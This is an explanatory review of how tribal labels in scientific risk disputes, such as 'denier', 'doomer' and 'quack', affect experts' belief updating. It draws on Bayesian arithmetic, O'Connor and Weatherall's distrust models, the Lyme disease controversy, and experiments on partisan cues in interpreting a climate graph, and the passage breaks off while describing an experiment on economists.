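# How tribal labels in scientific risk controversies affect the way experts update their beliefs

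## What are tribal labels, and what would show that they change an expert's mind?

A tribal label is a name that assigns a person to a side in a dispute, whether that person chose it or others imposed it. Scientific controversies over risk, in which researchers disagree about how dangerous something is, readily produce such labels. Examples include "alarmist" and "denier" in climate science, "doomer" in the argument over artificial intelligence, and "quack" in medicine. A camp is a group of people who share a label, even if they agree on very little, or who share a conclusion in a dispute, even if the group has no name.

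Psychologists, economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied how taking a side affects the way people handle evidence, though most of their experiments concern voters. Experts differ from voters in that governments and patients depend on them to change their minds when the data change. A label might make it easier for experts to dismiss the other side's data. But it is much harder to show that the label itself makes a disagreement last than to show that camps exist and their members disagree.

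### Chosen names and imposed names

The dispute over Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, has produced both labels that experts adopt and labels that others impose on them. Since the early 1990s, specialists have argued over whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help. Doctors who diagnose "chronic Lyme" and prescribe long intravenous treatment call themselves "Lyme-literate", a flattering label. Establishment physicians regard the same doctors as quacks, according to O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017). In climate science, "alarmist" is an imposed label, since few scientists would introduce themselves that way.

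Labels also differ in what they convey about a person. "Lockdown sceptic", from the COVID-19 pandemic, roughly summarises someone's position on one question. "Quack" implies incompetence or bad faith, so a reader who accepts the label has grounds to discount everything the person publishes, including good trials. Some labels can describe either a belief or the person who holds it. "Doomer", for example, may refer to someone's high estimate of the chance of catastrophe or to their temperament.

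*Labeling opinions in the climate debate* (2015), a review of the academic literature on such labels, argues that they reflect a combative debate, help make it combative, and shut people of all views out of constructive discussion. This causal claim is plausible, but a debate that was already combative would also produce harsh labels, so their presence cannot show which came first.

### How evidence should move a belief

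A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. Belief updating is the change in that credence when new evidence arrives. The usual standard for doing it correctly is Bayes' theorem, which Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, sets out in terms of odds:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds express what the person believed before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

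Suppose two toxicologists disagree about whether a food additive is dangerous. One has a credence of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) that it is, and the other has a credence of 80% (4 to 1). A new study reports a result that is three times as likely if the additive is dangerous as if it is safe. The doubter's odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%, and the believer's become 12 to 1, or about 92%. Both have updated correctly, and they still disagree about whether the additive is probably dangerous. If further independent studies of equal weight point the same way, their credences change as follows.

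| | Before | After one study | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| Believer | 80% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

Disagreement that persists after one or more studies is therefore not proof of bias, even if it widens. In an example of Kahan's, a Democrat who starts out 33% confident that humans are causing climate change and a Republican who starts at 1% read the same study. Both judge its result to be three times as likely if humans are responsible as if they are not. The Democrat moves to 60% and the Republican to 3%, so the gap between them grows from 32 points to 57, although both gave the study the same weight.

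Kahan points out that someone who has already read a study has already taken it into account, so seeing it again should not change their view. This complication applies especially to experts. If an experimenter shows them a well-known trial and their views don't change, the reason may be that they already knew about it.

Bayes' theorem does not specify where the likelihood ratio comes from. A person can derive it from the quality of the methods, from what they already believe (confirmation bias), or from what their own group would like to be true. The arithmetic is the same in every case. If a label does interfere with an expert's updating, it most likely does so by changing the weight the expert gives to a finding before applying the theorem.

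### Polarization

Polarization is a lasting split in which groups hold opposed beliefs and fail to converge, or move further apart, as evidence accumulates. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that some authors use the word only when two people with opposed beliefs see identical evidence and each becomes surer of their own side. Failure to converge and movement in opposite directions need different explanations, since two people can revise their beliefs in the same direction and still disagree.

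Opposite movement looks much more damning, and many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, examined when that verdict holds. They call the general case contrary updating, and define it for two people A and B, a hypothesis H and data D by the condition

[P_A(H|D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H|D) − P_B(H)] < 0

In words, one person's credence in H rises on seeing D and the other's falls. Bayes' theorem rules this out, whatever their priors, if only H and D matter and both people agree on how probable D is under each hypothesis.

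Adding one more factor changes the result. Two doctors are deciding between two diseases, and a test shows that the patient has high cholesterol. High cholesterol is most likely in a patient who has Disease 1 and low blood sugar, or Disease 2 and high blood sugar. A doctor who assumes the patient's blood sugar is low should therefore move towards Disease 1, and one who assumes it is high should move towards Disease 2. The two doctors end up further apart after reading the same test result, though neither has made an error.

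The extra factor can be a source's reputation. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp imagined two managers who learn that a candidate for promotion appears in a directory of notable people. One manager believes the directory is reputable and is impressed, while the other believes it is a sham that only weak candidates mention and thinks less of the candidate. The 2014 paper applies similar reasoning to a famous 1979 experiment, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and both became more convinced of their views. Suppose a participant believes that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagree with the participant. The participant will then give little weight to a study against their view, because it is unsurprising, and much more to a study in its favour, because that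 result must have overcome the researchers' leanings. Experts who feel outnumbered in their field may well reason the same way.

Even unlimited evidence does not guarantee agreement. Classical results show that Bayesians who know how to interpret the evidence will eventually converge. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that very slight uncertainty about how to interpret it can leave them in substantial disagreement forever.

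### The test for a label effect, and its rivals

A label effect occurs when the same evidence moves the same kind of expert less because a label is attached. Neither lasting disagreement nor movement in opposite directions is enough to prove it. The label may apply to the author of the evidence or to the expert who reads it. In the toxicology example, the doubter who went from 20% to 43% might go only to 27% on hearing that an "alarmist" ran the study. The label would then have halved the likelihood ratio, from 3 to 1.5.

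Four other factors can produce the same stubbornness without a label. Two of them are different priors, as the arithmetic above shows, and different values. Kim's *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* gives the example of an argument against gun control based on the claim that handgun accidents kill few small children. A reader may accept the number but reject the argument because they give those deaths more weight than a right to bear arms. In risk disputes, the question of whether something is dangerous often hides the question of whether it is dangerous enough to act on, and experts can agree on the first but disagree on the second.

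Financial interest is a third possibility. Lyme-literate doctors suspect that their opponents serve an industry that would rather not pay for long treatment, and someone with money at stake might resist the evidence whatever label they were given. O'Connor and Weatherall doubt that this explains much of the Lyme dispute, since most physicians on both sides appear to want to relieve their patients.

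The hardest rival explanation to rule out is distrust that a source has earned through a poor record. An oncologist who ignores a news story about a herbal cure for cancer is making sensible use of medical knowledge. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) describes two people who dismiss a scientific report on climate change and accept an article calling climate change a hoax. One wants to remain a sceptic, while the other wants the truth but trusts the news outlet more than the scientists. Their behaviour looks the same to an observer, a problem the paper calls "observational equivalence". However, better evidence from a source the second person trusts might persuade that person, but probably not the first.

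### Telling the explanations apart

Randomly assigning which readers see the label removes several of these rival explanations, because the labelled and unlabelled groups will then have the same priors, values and interests on average. Kim's larger experiment comes close to this design. Its 4,506 participants received either a message about the effect of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, on medical costs or an unrelated text about Greek debt. Some versions of the message gave only facts, while others added insults to the same facts, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Beforehand, partisans had written either about their dissatisfaction with their own party or about why they preferred it and disliked the other one.

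In the calm condition, unwelcome facts shifted people's attitudes to the law by 6 percentage points on average, and Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction. When people saw the insults, did the hostile writing task, or both, the shift was only 3 points. The shift from welcome facts rose from 4 points to 7. The facts were the same, so the hostility must have caused the difference. Still, an insult in a message differs from a label on a scientist, and the participants were members of the public judging a law.

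Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that telling people which party endorses a claim may change how reliable they think the claim is, as well as their motives. Randomisation does not separate these two effects. The same problem applies to a phrase like "industry shill", which is an insult but also, if accurate, useful information. An expert who gives less weight to a shill's study may be reasoning well.

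One way to test whether a label changes how people read other information is to vary when they learn it. The order of information makes no difference to a Bayesian's final belief. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, ran two experiments based on this principle, using real American ballot propositions. An endorsement from a participant's own party had more than twice the influence of a reason in the proposition's favour, but it had no more influence when it came before the other information than when it came after. So despite its large influence, there was no sign that it had changed how people read the rest. The second experiment left out the parties and told participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more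 likely to say they would back the measure than those arguing against it. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Experts in a public controversy spend a lot of time arguing, so this result may be more relevant to them than the null result on party endorsements.

Another approach compares how much people say a fact would change their opinion with how much it does. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which people predicted that a fact about murder rates, if true, would change their views a lot. Others who were just given the fact did not change their views. Distrust of the fact seems unlikely to explain this, because people who had first answered the hypothetical question were more likely to change their views when given the real figure.

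Psychologists disagree about how to measure stubbornness. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*, brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people update their beliefs in the direction of evidence. The team then used a survey of 2,012 people to choose balanced pairs of political statements and sources that left and right trusted about equally. Across two studies with 6,181 participants, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so ideology explained very little once differences in prior belief and trust were largely removed.

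### Which evidence isolates the label best

Randomised experiments isolate the effect of a label better than any other method, especially when they also vary the order, but their participants are a weakness. By Kahan's standard, subjects must be typical of the people a study is meant to model, so a sample of the public cannot stand in for epidemiologists. Kahan would not even accept workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where Kim found participants, as typical of the public.

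Studies that track real experts' beliefs over time show whose beliefs changed, by how much, and after what evidence. But these studies don't assign labels at random, so an expert who joins a camp and then stops updating may have joined because their mind was already made up.

Citation networks are weaker evidence. They cover whole fields over decades and can show that researchers cite their own side more than the other, a tendency known as homophily. But citations don't measure how strongly a scientist believes a claim. A scientist may read an opponent's paper and change their mind a little without ever citing it, or cite it only to attack it.

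Case histories are the least able to isolate the label's effect, because the label, the money, the quarrel and the evidence all occur together. They are still the best source for the order of events and for what experts on each side had read. In the Lyme dispute, each side has access to the other's studies and gives them little weight. We cannot tell from the history alone whether establishment physicians discounted the other side's studies because they thought the researchers were quacks, or came to think the researchers were quacks because the studies hadn't convinced them.

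## How could a label keep evidence from changing a mind?

A label could weaken the effect of evidence by giving an expert something to lose by being persuaded, and therefore a motive to reach a particular conclusion. It could also make the expert doubt whoever supplied the evidence, which can happen even if the expert wants only the truth.

### The cost of leaving a camp

Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence in the way that keeps a person in good standing with a group they value. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, argues that this serves the individual's interests. An ordinary American who is wrong about climate change does no noticeable harm, because one person's vote or shopping has no effect on the climate. But where opinions about the climate have become signs of loyalty, someone who disagrees with their group may look untrustworthy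 or stupid to the people they depend on for friendship and practical help. People therefore benefit from reading the evidence as their group does, and Kahan thinks they do so unconsciously. If everyone does this, governments are slower to adopt policies that fit the evidence, and everyone is worse off.

Kahan predicted that better reasoners would be better at finding fault with unwelcome evidence, so this account does not rely on poor reasoning. A study of 1,750 American adults partly supported the prediction. Those who scored highest on a short test of reflective thinking showed the most ideological bias, though reflection made a meaningful difference in only one of the two conditions in which left and right diverged. If the pattern holds for experts, their skill with data will not protect them from this bias.

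Most scientific facts have no connection with anyone's identity. Americans do not split along political lines, for example, over whether pasteurisation removes infectious agents from milk. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) argues that such splits arise when social meanings fuse a factual claim with membership of a group. A word like "denier" makes that connection explicit by classifying people according to their answer to a scientific question. A climatologist who comes to think that warming will be slightly slower than expected then has to worry about what colleagues will call them, as well as whether they are right.

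Kahan's calculation gives a different result for experts, because their mistakes can harm patients or mislead a government, and rivals may expose those mistakes. Training may also help experts resist bias. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two problems about the meaning of a law to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They varied the details so that finding a violation would suit one cultural outlook in one version and a different outlook in the other. Members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when it suited their outlook. The figure was about 12 points for students, 2 for lawyers and minus 5 for judges, and the last two were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet the same judges and lawyers were divided along cultural lines about the risks of climate change and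 legal marijuana, much as the public was.

Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training teaches people which features of a problem matter, and that this protects their judgement inside their own field but not outside it. They expect the same of climate scientists, but acknowledge that only a study of those scientists could settle the matter. Training may protect judgement less in a live controversy. The judges and lawyers largely agreed on how to solve the problems, whereas experts in a scientific dispute may disagree about which methods to trust. The pressure on the judges also came from cultural loyalties outside the law, but a camp such as the "Lyme-literate" doctors exists inside the profession, and its members may be partly defending their own training.

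### How large is the cost?

People may overestimate what they would lose by changing sides. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) asked some American partisans how members of their own party would react if they adopted the other party's view on abortion, immigration or guns. Others reported how they would react to a fellow member who had done so. Across ten studies with 4,535 participants, people expected much more rejection than they would have faced, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. The researchers traced part of this error to a fear of seeming disloyal, and the error shrank when people first reflected on their past loyalty to the party.

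In a pilot survey of 131 partisans who had changed their minds about a political issue during the previous year, those who expected harsher treatment were somewhat more likely to keep quiet about the change. If experts also hide such changes, their camp will look more unanimous than it is, and anyone who judges their beliefs from their public statements will underestimate how much the evidence has changed their minds.

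Scientists similarly overestimate how much a failed replication will hurt their reputations. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), Fetterman and Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding. Those who imagined the finding was their own rated the expected damage to their reputation at 2.87 on a five-point scale, while those who imagined it was someone else's rated the damage at 2.24. Participants rated the damage lower for a colleague who admitted the error (2.09) than for one who insisted that the effect was real (2.38).

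These cases were hypothetical, and most of the recruitment channels were in psychology. Giving up one finding is also easier than joining people whom one's friends regard as quacks. Still, an exaggerated fear can deter an expert from breaking with the group as much as an accurate one.

### Distrust without a motive: the Lyme disease dispute

Source discounting means giving evidence less weight because of who produced or reported it. It can stop evidence from persuading people even when they have no stake in the answer. According to Druckman and McGrath, research on public attitudes to climate change is as consistent with source discounting as with motivated reasoning.

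The Lyme disease dispute suggests how a label could keep evidence from changing scientists' minds. According to O'Connor and Weatherall, the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified the disease in the mid-1970s, after hundreds of people in and around Lyme, Connecticut, developed joint pain, extreme fatigue and "brain fog". Steere and others linked the illness to tick bites, and the entomologist Willy Burgdorfer isolated the bacterium that causes it. Antibiotics usually worked. In the early 1990s, Steere began to worry that doctors were diagnosing Lyme in patients with otherwise unexplained symptoms and giving them unnecessary antibiotics. He called for more careful diagnosis, and angry patients sent him death threats.

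Both camps have evidence. Lyme-literate doctors point to experiments in which macaques and other animals still tested positive after intensive antibiotic treatment and could pass the bacterium back to ticks. Establishment physicians point to randomised trials in which long courses of antibiotics did not help patients with chronic symptoms, many of whom do not test positive for Lyme. These physicians attribute the symptoms to damage left by an earlier infection, or to other poorly understood conditions such as fibromyalgia.

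These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the animal experiments test whether the bacterium survives and the trials test whether more antibiotics make patients better. The bacterium could sometimes survive and long treatment could still fail. Doctors who trusted one another's work could have started from that possibility, but these two camps do not trust each other.

### A model of scientists who stop listening

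O'Connor and Weatherall built a mathematical model to find out whether distrust alone could split a scientific community in this way. The scientists in the model choose repeatedly between two actions, much as doctors might choose between two pills. They all know that action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists know only that its probability is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε.

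Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those with a credence of at least 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, while the others use A. Everyone then sees all the results and updates. Only trials of B are informative, because the success rate of A is already known. All the scientists want the same thing and report their data honestly.

If they trust one another completely, they always end up agreeing, usually that B is better. Sometimes a run of unlucky results pushes everyone's credence that B is better below 0.5. They then stop trying B and never discover the mistake.

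To add distrust, O'Connor and Weatherall use Jeffrey's rule, a method for updating on uncertain evidence that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised. Suppose Ian tells Jill that he has observed some evidence, E, that bears on a hypothesis, H. Jill works out what she would believe if E had really occurred and what she would believe if it had not. She then averages the two, weighted by how likely she thinks it is that E occurred:

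P_f(H) = P_i(H|E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H|not E) × P_f(not E)

Here P_i is a probability before Ian's report and P_f is one after it. Jill's trust in the report, P_f(E), depends on the distance d between her credence and Ian's, and on a number m that sets how fast trust falls as distance grows. In one version of the model, Jill ignores people whose beliefs are too far from hers:

P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P_i(E))

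In the other version she suspects distant colleagues of trying to mislead her, and moves away from what their evidence seems to show. O'Connor and Weatherall call this anti-updating:

P_f(E) = max(1 − d × m × (1 − P_i(E)), 0)

The formulas give the same answer until d × m reaches 1, when Ian's report leaves Jill's credence in E unchanged. Above 1, his report still has no effect under the first formula, but under the second it makes her think E is less likely.

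Suppose Jill's credence in H is 0.5, and that E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. Before hearing from Ian, she gives E a probability of 0.75. Her credence in H would rise to 0.6 if she were certain that E had occurred, and fall to 0.2 if she were certain that it had not. Ian's credence in H is 0.9, so the difference between their credences, d, is 0.4.

| m | Jill's credence that E occurred | Jill's new credence in H |
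|---|---|---|
| 0 (full trust) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3, ignoring | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3, anti-updating | 0.70 | 0.48 |

If d × m is at most 1, Jill moves 1 − d × m times as far as she would with full trust. When m is 2, she moves a fifth as far.

### What happens to the whole community

O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with between 2 and 20 scientists and values of m from 0 to 3. When scientists ignored distant colleagues, about 50% of runs ended in stable polarization, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings chosen. Using a high m in more of the runs, for example, would have produced more polarization. They also count a run as polarized even if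 only one scientist holds out permanently, so the 50% includes communities without two sizable camps.

Stable polarization never occurs when m is 1 or less, because no two scientists' credences are ever far enough apart for them to ignore each other completely. They do take longer to agree, about two or three times as long on average when m is 1. But when m is 1.1, a scientist with a credence of 0.04 ignores one with a credence of 0.99.

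Other formulas for trust gave similar results, as long as the scientists ignored evidence from sufficiently distant people. If they always gave that evidence some weight, they eventually agreed, though this could take so long that the split was effectively permanent. A label that makes experts give the other side's evidence less weight should therefore delay agreement, but it could prevent agreement only if it made them ignore that evidence entirely.

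Distrust can also lead to more distrust. In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, two scientists start with credences of 0.6 and 0.3. The more confident one tries B ten times, sees seven successes and moves to 0.88. The doubter moves to 0.45, but would have moved to about 0.68 with full trust in the result. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the doubter will trust the next result even less.

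As m rises, more of the community ends up believing that A is better. Anti-updating usually makes this worse because it drives the doubters' credences towards zero, including those of moderates whom other moderates might have persuaded.

### Where a label comes in

The scientists in this model have no labels, and each knows exactly what the others believe. Real experts usually have to guess, and a label makes guessing easy. Suppose that m is 2 and Ian's credence is 0.7. If Jill knows this, his evidence moves her credence from 0.50 to 0.56. But if she has heard only that Ian is an "alarmist", and assumes that he shares his camp's typical credence of 0.95, the same evidence moves her only to 0.51. Her rule for trusting people hasn't changed, but the label has reduced the effect of the evidence by five-sixths.

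The label does harm in this example because it is inaccurate. If Ian had really been at 0.95, Jill would have discounted his evidence just as heavily without the label. Labels should therefore do the most damage to moderates, whom others mistake for more extreme members of their camp. Without the label, the other side would find moderates the easiest to trust. The mistake becomes harder to correct if moderates keep their doubts to themselves, as many of the partisans in the survey by Spelman and colleagues did.

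An insulting label such as "quack" could also raise m, so that a listener distrusts the person more at any given distance.

### Distrust that spreads from one topic to another

Experts who disagree about one question often disagree about others that have no obvious connection with it. A shared ideology is the usual explanation. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, showed that distrust can produce the same pattern without one. Their scientists work on two unrelated problems at once and judge one another by their beliefs about both. The distance between two people is now

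d = √[(difference on topic 1)² + (difference on topic 2)²]

Suppose again that m is 2 and Ian is at 0.7, with no label attached. If he and Jill also differ by 0.4 on an unrelated question, d rises from 0.2 to about 0.45. Ian's evidence then moves Jill only to 0.51, as it did when she misjudged his position.

Over many rounds, scientists end up listening to the same colleagues about both topics, so their beliefs change together. At every setting that allowed polarization on both topics, beliefs about the two were more strongly correlated than when scientists decided how much to trust each other separately for each topic. The effect also appeared with three topics but was generally smaller. Chance determined which beliefs ended up together. When distrust was very strong, the community could split into four factions that didn't trust each other, one for each combination of answers on the two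 topics.

In a variant with something closer to a label, half the scientists start out certain that the first claim is true and the other half certain that it is false, and neither half can change its mind. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that this fixed belief could just as well be a social identity, such as membership of a political party. Two scientists from opposite groups are always at least 1 apart, so if m is 1 or more they ignore each other's evidence completely, even if they agree exactly on the new question. In the original model, two scientists who agreed on that question would trust each other fully.

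As distrust grew, the groups became more likely to split over the new question, and they tended to split along their existing division. Neither identity favoured a particular answer, and the group that was right varied from run to run. A field that already has two named camps could divide over a new hazard in the same way, before anyone had a scientific reason to expect the camps to differ.

This result depends on Weatherall and O'Connor's assumption that scientists treat every additional disagreement as a further reason for distrust. They note that people might instead judge a colleague by the topic on which they agree most. Two epidemiologists who disagreed about lockdowns might then trust each other because they agreed about vaccines, and having more topics to discuss would bring them closer together.

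### When is it reasonable to discount a source?

Scientists would be foolish to give every source equal weight. In 1954 the heads of the big American tobacco companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking. It selectively circulated misleading results, and outsiders had little way to tell it from an honest research body. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one scientist in a community behaves like this committee, testing only the worse option and reporting inflated success. The others reach better beliefs if they can learn to give less weight to sources whose results look improbable to them.

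Jill's discounting can even count as ordinary Bayesian updating. If she has suitable beliefs about how often Ian would report E when it had not happened, Bayes' theorem gives the same answer as the trust formulas. Whether her discounting is reasonable then depends on whether she has good grounds for those beliefs. O'Connor and Weatherall consider it justifiable to treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability, because Jill's own beliefs are her clearest guide to whether Ian tends to get things right, but they do not claim that doing so is rational.

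The worked example shows a weakness in that defence. Jill's credence in H is 0.5, so she has no opinion either way, yet she counts Ian's confidence against him. He may be confident because he has seen more evidence. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust someone when the matter is well established, as when a paediatrician insists that cow's milk contains no nutrition, but in a real controversy the reliability of Jill's own view is also in dispute.

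It is better to judge a source by its record than by its conclusions. O'Connor and Weatherall mention another model, in which people learn to consult the colleagues who have been most reliable in the past, and the community often does very well. They also suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's. This could expose a body like the tobacco committee without penalising honest scientists who interpret ordinary data in an unusual way. But they did not test the idea, and it could fail badly if most of a field shared the same mistake, as Lyme-literate doctors would presumably say of theirs.

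The label "tobacco-funded" describes how a study came about, and may be a good reason to check it more carefully. "Alarmist" mostly describes what the author concluded, so a reader who discounts a study because of that label is using the disagreement as evidence against the other side.

### What disagreement is good for, and what the models leave out

A field can also agree too quickly. If every scientist abandons B after a few unlucky trials, nobody will find out that it was better. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has argued that a temporary diversity of beliefs protects against this, because some people keep testing an unpopular option long enough to learn whether it works. Weatherall and O'Connor found a small effect of this kind in the variant with fixed groups, where the share of true beliefs rose slightly as m increased from 0 to about 0.7, then fell sharply. Up to that point, distrust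 slowed learning, but everyone still had some influence on everyone else, so enough evidence could eventually persuade them.

The models omit some things that matter in the Lyme dispute. In the simulations, scientists who prefer A produce no informative evidence, so in a lasting split one side collects the data and the other ignores it. In the Lyme dispute, both camps publish studies, and either might be right about one of the questions and wrong about the other. The simulated scientists have no careers to protect, no financial interests and no conflicting values, and journals do not filter their results. The scientists also do not check one another's methods, which might lead real experts to trust a study by someone they disagree with. Weatherall and O'Connor describe their work as "how possibly" modelling. It shows that distrust would be enough to split a community of honest scientists,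 but not that distrust caused the split in any particular community.

Motivated reasoning and distrust would lead experts to react differently to welcome news from the other side. Suppose a Lyme-literate clinic published a trial in which long antibiotic treatment failed. An establishment physician who simply distrusted the clinic would give this trial as little weight as the clinic's other trials, whereas one who was protecting their own camp would be glad to cite it. This test is imperfect, because an unbiased physician might also give extra weight to a result that went against its authors' leanings.

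## Do labels change how people judge evidence in experiments?

The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations discount one another because the model's rules require it. Two large experiments came close to testing whether a label makes real people do the same. In one, members of the public interpreted a climate graph, and in the other, economists judged statements about economics.

### A graph of Arctic sea ice

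In 2013 satellites recorded more Arctic sea ice than in 2012, the lowest year on record. The amount was still the sixth lowest ever measured, and the 30-year trend was downward. According to Akpan's *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts* (2018), the Daily Mail and Fox News nevertheless reported a 60% increase and "global cooling". A NASA graph that ended with this rise also misled many readers, who mistook the last point for the trend.

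Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, used the graph to test whether political cues stop people from learning from one another. They recruited 2,400 people through Mechanical Turk, half liberal and half conservative, and asked each to forecast the amount of Arctic sea ice in 2025. Everyone answered once alone and then had two chances to revise. A forecast had the right direction if it was lower than the last point on the graph, in line with NASA's projections. Participants could earn up to $2.50 for accuracy, but did not know that the standard came from NASA.

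People in the control groups revised their answers without learning what anyone else thought. The others joined networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, where each person was linked to four others and saw the average of those four people's answers. There were three kinds of network:

- In the first, participants saw the average and nothing about politics.
- In the second, the logos of the Democratic and Republican parties also appeared below the average.
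- In the third, participants saw the average along with each neighbour's username and political ideology.

At first, about 60% of conservatives and 74% of liberals got the direction right. Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* that these figures rose to 88% and 86% in the networks without political cues, where people saw the average of four strangers' answers. In the control groups, where people had only extra time to think, conservatives improved by about 3 percentage points and liberals by about 5.

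This benefit seemed to disappear when the party logos were on the screen. "The improvements vanished completely with the mere suggestion of political party," Centola told Sloane. Akpan describes the same pattern in the networks that showed each neighbour's politics.

The claim about logos is the more surprising of the two, because everyone saw both logos and neither was attached to anyone's answer, so participants could not use them to work out which answers to distrust. If the logos did prevent learning, ordinary source discounting was probably not the reason, although the logos may have reminded people that some of their neighbours were probably opponents. Dannagal Young, a communications psychologist who was not involved in the study, suggested to Akpan that people who are reminded of their party think as partisans first. Guilbeault and colleagues are more cautious, and say that their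 results fit many psychological explanations and do not show which is correct.

### Did the political cues really make the difference?

The experiment provides weaker evidence on this point than Centola's remark suggests. Guilbeault and colleagues collected the data in three periods over about a year and tested a different kind of network in each. Within each period, they randomly assigned participants to a network or a control group. But whether someone in a network saw party logos depended on when they took part. People's first answers did not differ significantly between the periods, which is reassuring, but their willingness to follow their peers could still have changed over the year.

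The statistical comparisons have a similar gap. The researchers checked the direction of each forecast and also measured how far it was from NASA's figure. The table gives the average fall in this error, in millions of square kilometres, between the first and last answers.

| | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Control groups | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Networks without political cues | 0.57 | 0.26 |
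| Networks with party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Networks showing neighbours' politics | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Conservatives improved by about the same amount in all three kinds of network. Liberals improved most when they could see their neighbours' politics. However, one unusual group lowered the liberals' average in the networks without cues, where the median improvement was 0.35.

In this analysis, Guilbeault and colleagues compared each kind of network with the control groups, but not with the other kinds. Conservatives in the networks without cues improved more than the controls, with a p-value of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were really none.) The p-value was 0.12 for each of the other two kinds of network. The researchers concluded that conservatives had learned from their peers mainly where there were no cues. But the p-values are close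 together, with 0.05 just meeting the usual threshold for significance and 0.12 just missing it. They are poor evidence that the networks differed in their effects, especially since the improvements were almost identical.

The direction of the forecasts gives more support to the idea that cues do harm. The two measures can disagree because someone who moves from just above the last point to just below it counts as corrected, but someone who improves a lot and stays above it does not. Conservatives who started with the wrong direction lowered their forecasts by 0.45 million square kilometres more in the networks without cues than in the control groups. In the networks with cues, they did not improve significantly more than the controls. The paper's abstract says that political cues "can" reduce learning from peers, which fits these results better than the claim that the improvements vanished.

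A smaller follow-up did assign the labels at random. Guilbeault and colleagues showed 677 new participants four answers that supposedly came from other people but were generated by the researchers. Two answers were above the last point on the graph, which was the wrong direction, and two were equally far below it, which was the right direction. Half the participants saw only the answers, while the other half also saw the word "conservative" beside the two high ones and "liberal" beside the two low ones. Conservatives who saw no labels became significantly more likely to get the direction right, but those who saw the labels did not. Liberals improved with or without labels. This is a better design, but the researchers again tested each group for improvement separately and did not report a test of whether the labels changed how much participants improved.

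All the participants were laypeople answering one question about one graph, and the researchers found no lasting effect on their beliefs about climate change. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn a good deal from the other side when they don't know whose answers they are seeing. In five extra networks made up only of conservatives, also without cues, 71% identified the right direction by the end, compared with 88% of conservatives in the mixed networks. Liberals did about equally well with or without conservatives in their network. A label could therefore do harm by separating people before they exchange any evidence, particularly if one side is making a mistake that the other could correct. But separation may not always do so much harm. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, from the same laboratory, concludes that groups can improve their estimates by sharing them despite partisan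 bias.

People may also separate themselves through their choice of whom to consult. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found in *Epistemic spillovers* that participants thought people who shared their politics were better at tasks unrelated to politics. Participants turned to these people even when others were more accurate, and were more influenced by them. Earned distrust cannot easily explain this, since political agreement did not predict skill at the task. The result also supports the assumption, in Weatherall and O'Connor's model of two unrelated scientific problems, that disagreement about one problem reduces trust on the other.

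### Economists judge the same words under different names

Experts might pay less attention to who is speaking because they know enough to judge what the person says. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested this on 2,425 economists in 19 countries, about 92% of whom were academics with a doctorate in economics. Each read the same 15 statements, on subjects such as inequality, free markets and intellectual property, and rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their 2019 working paper of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

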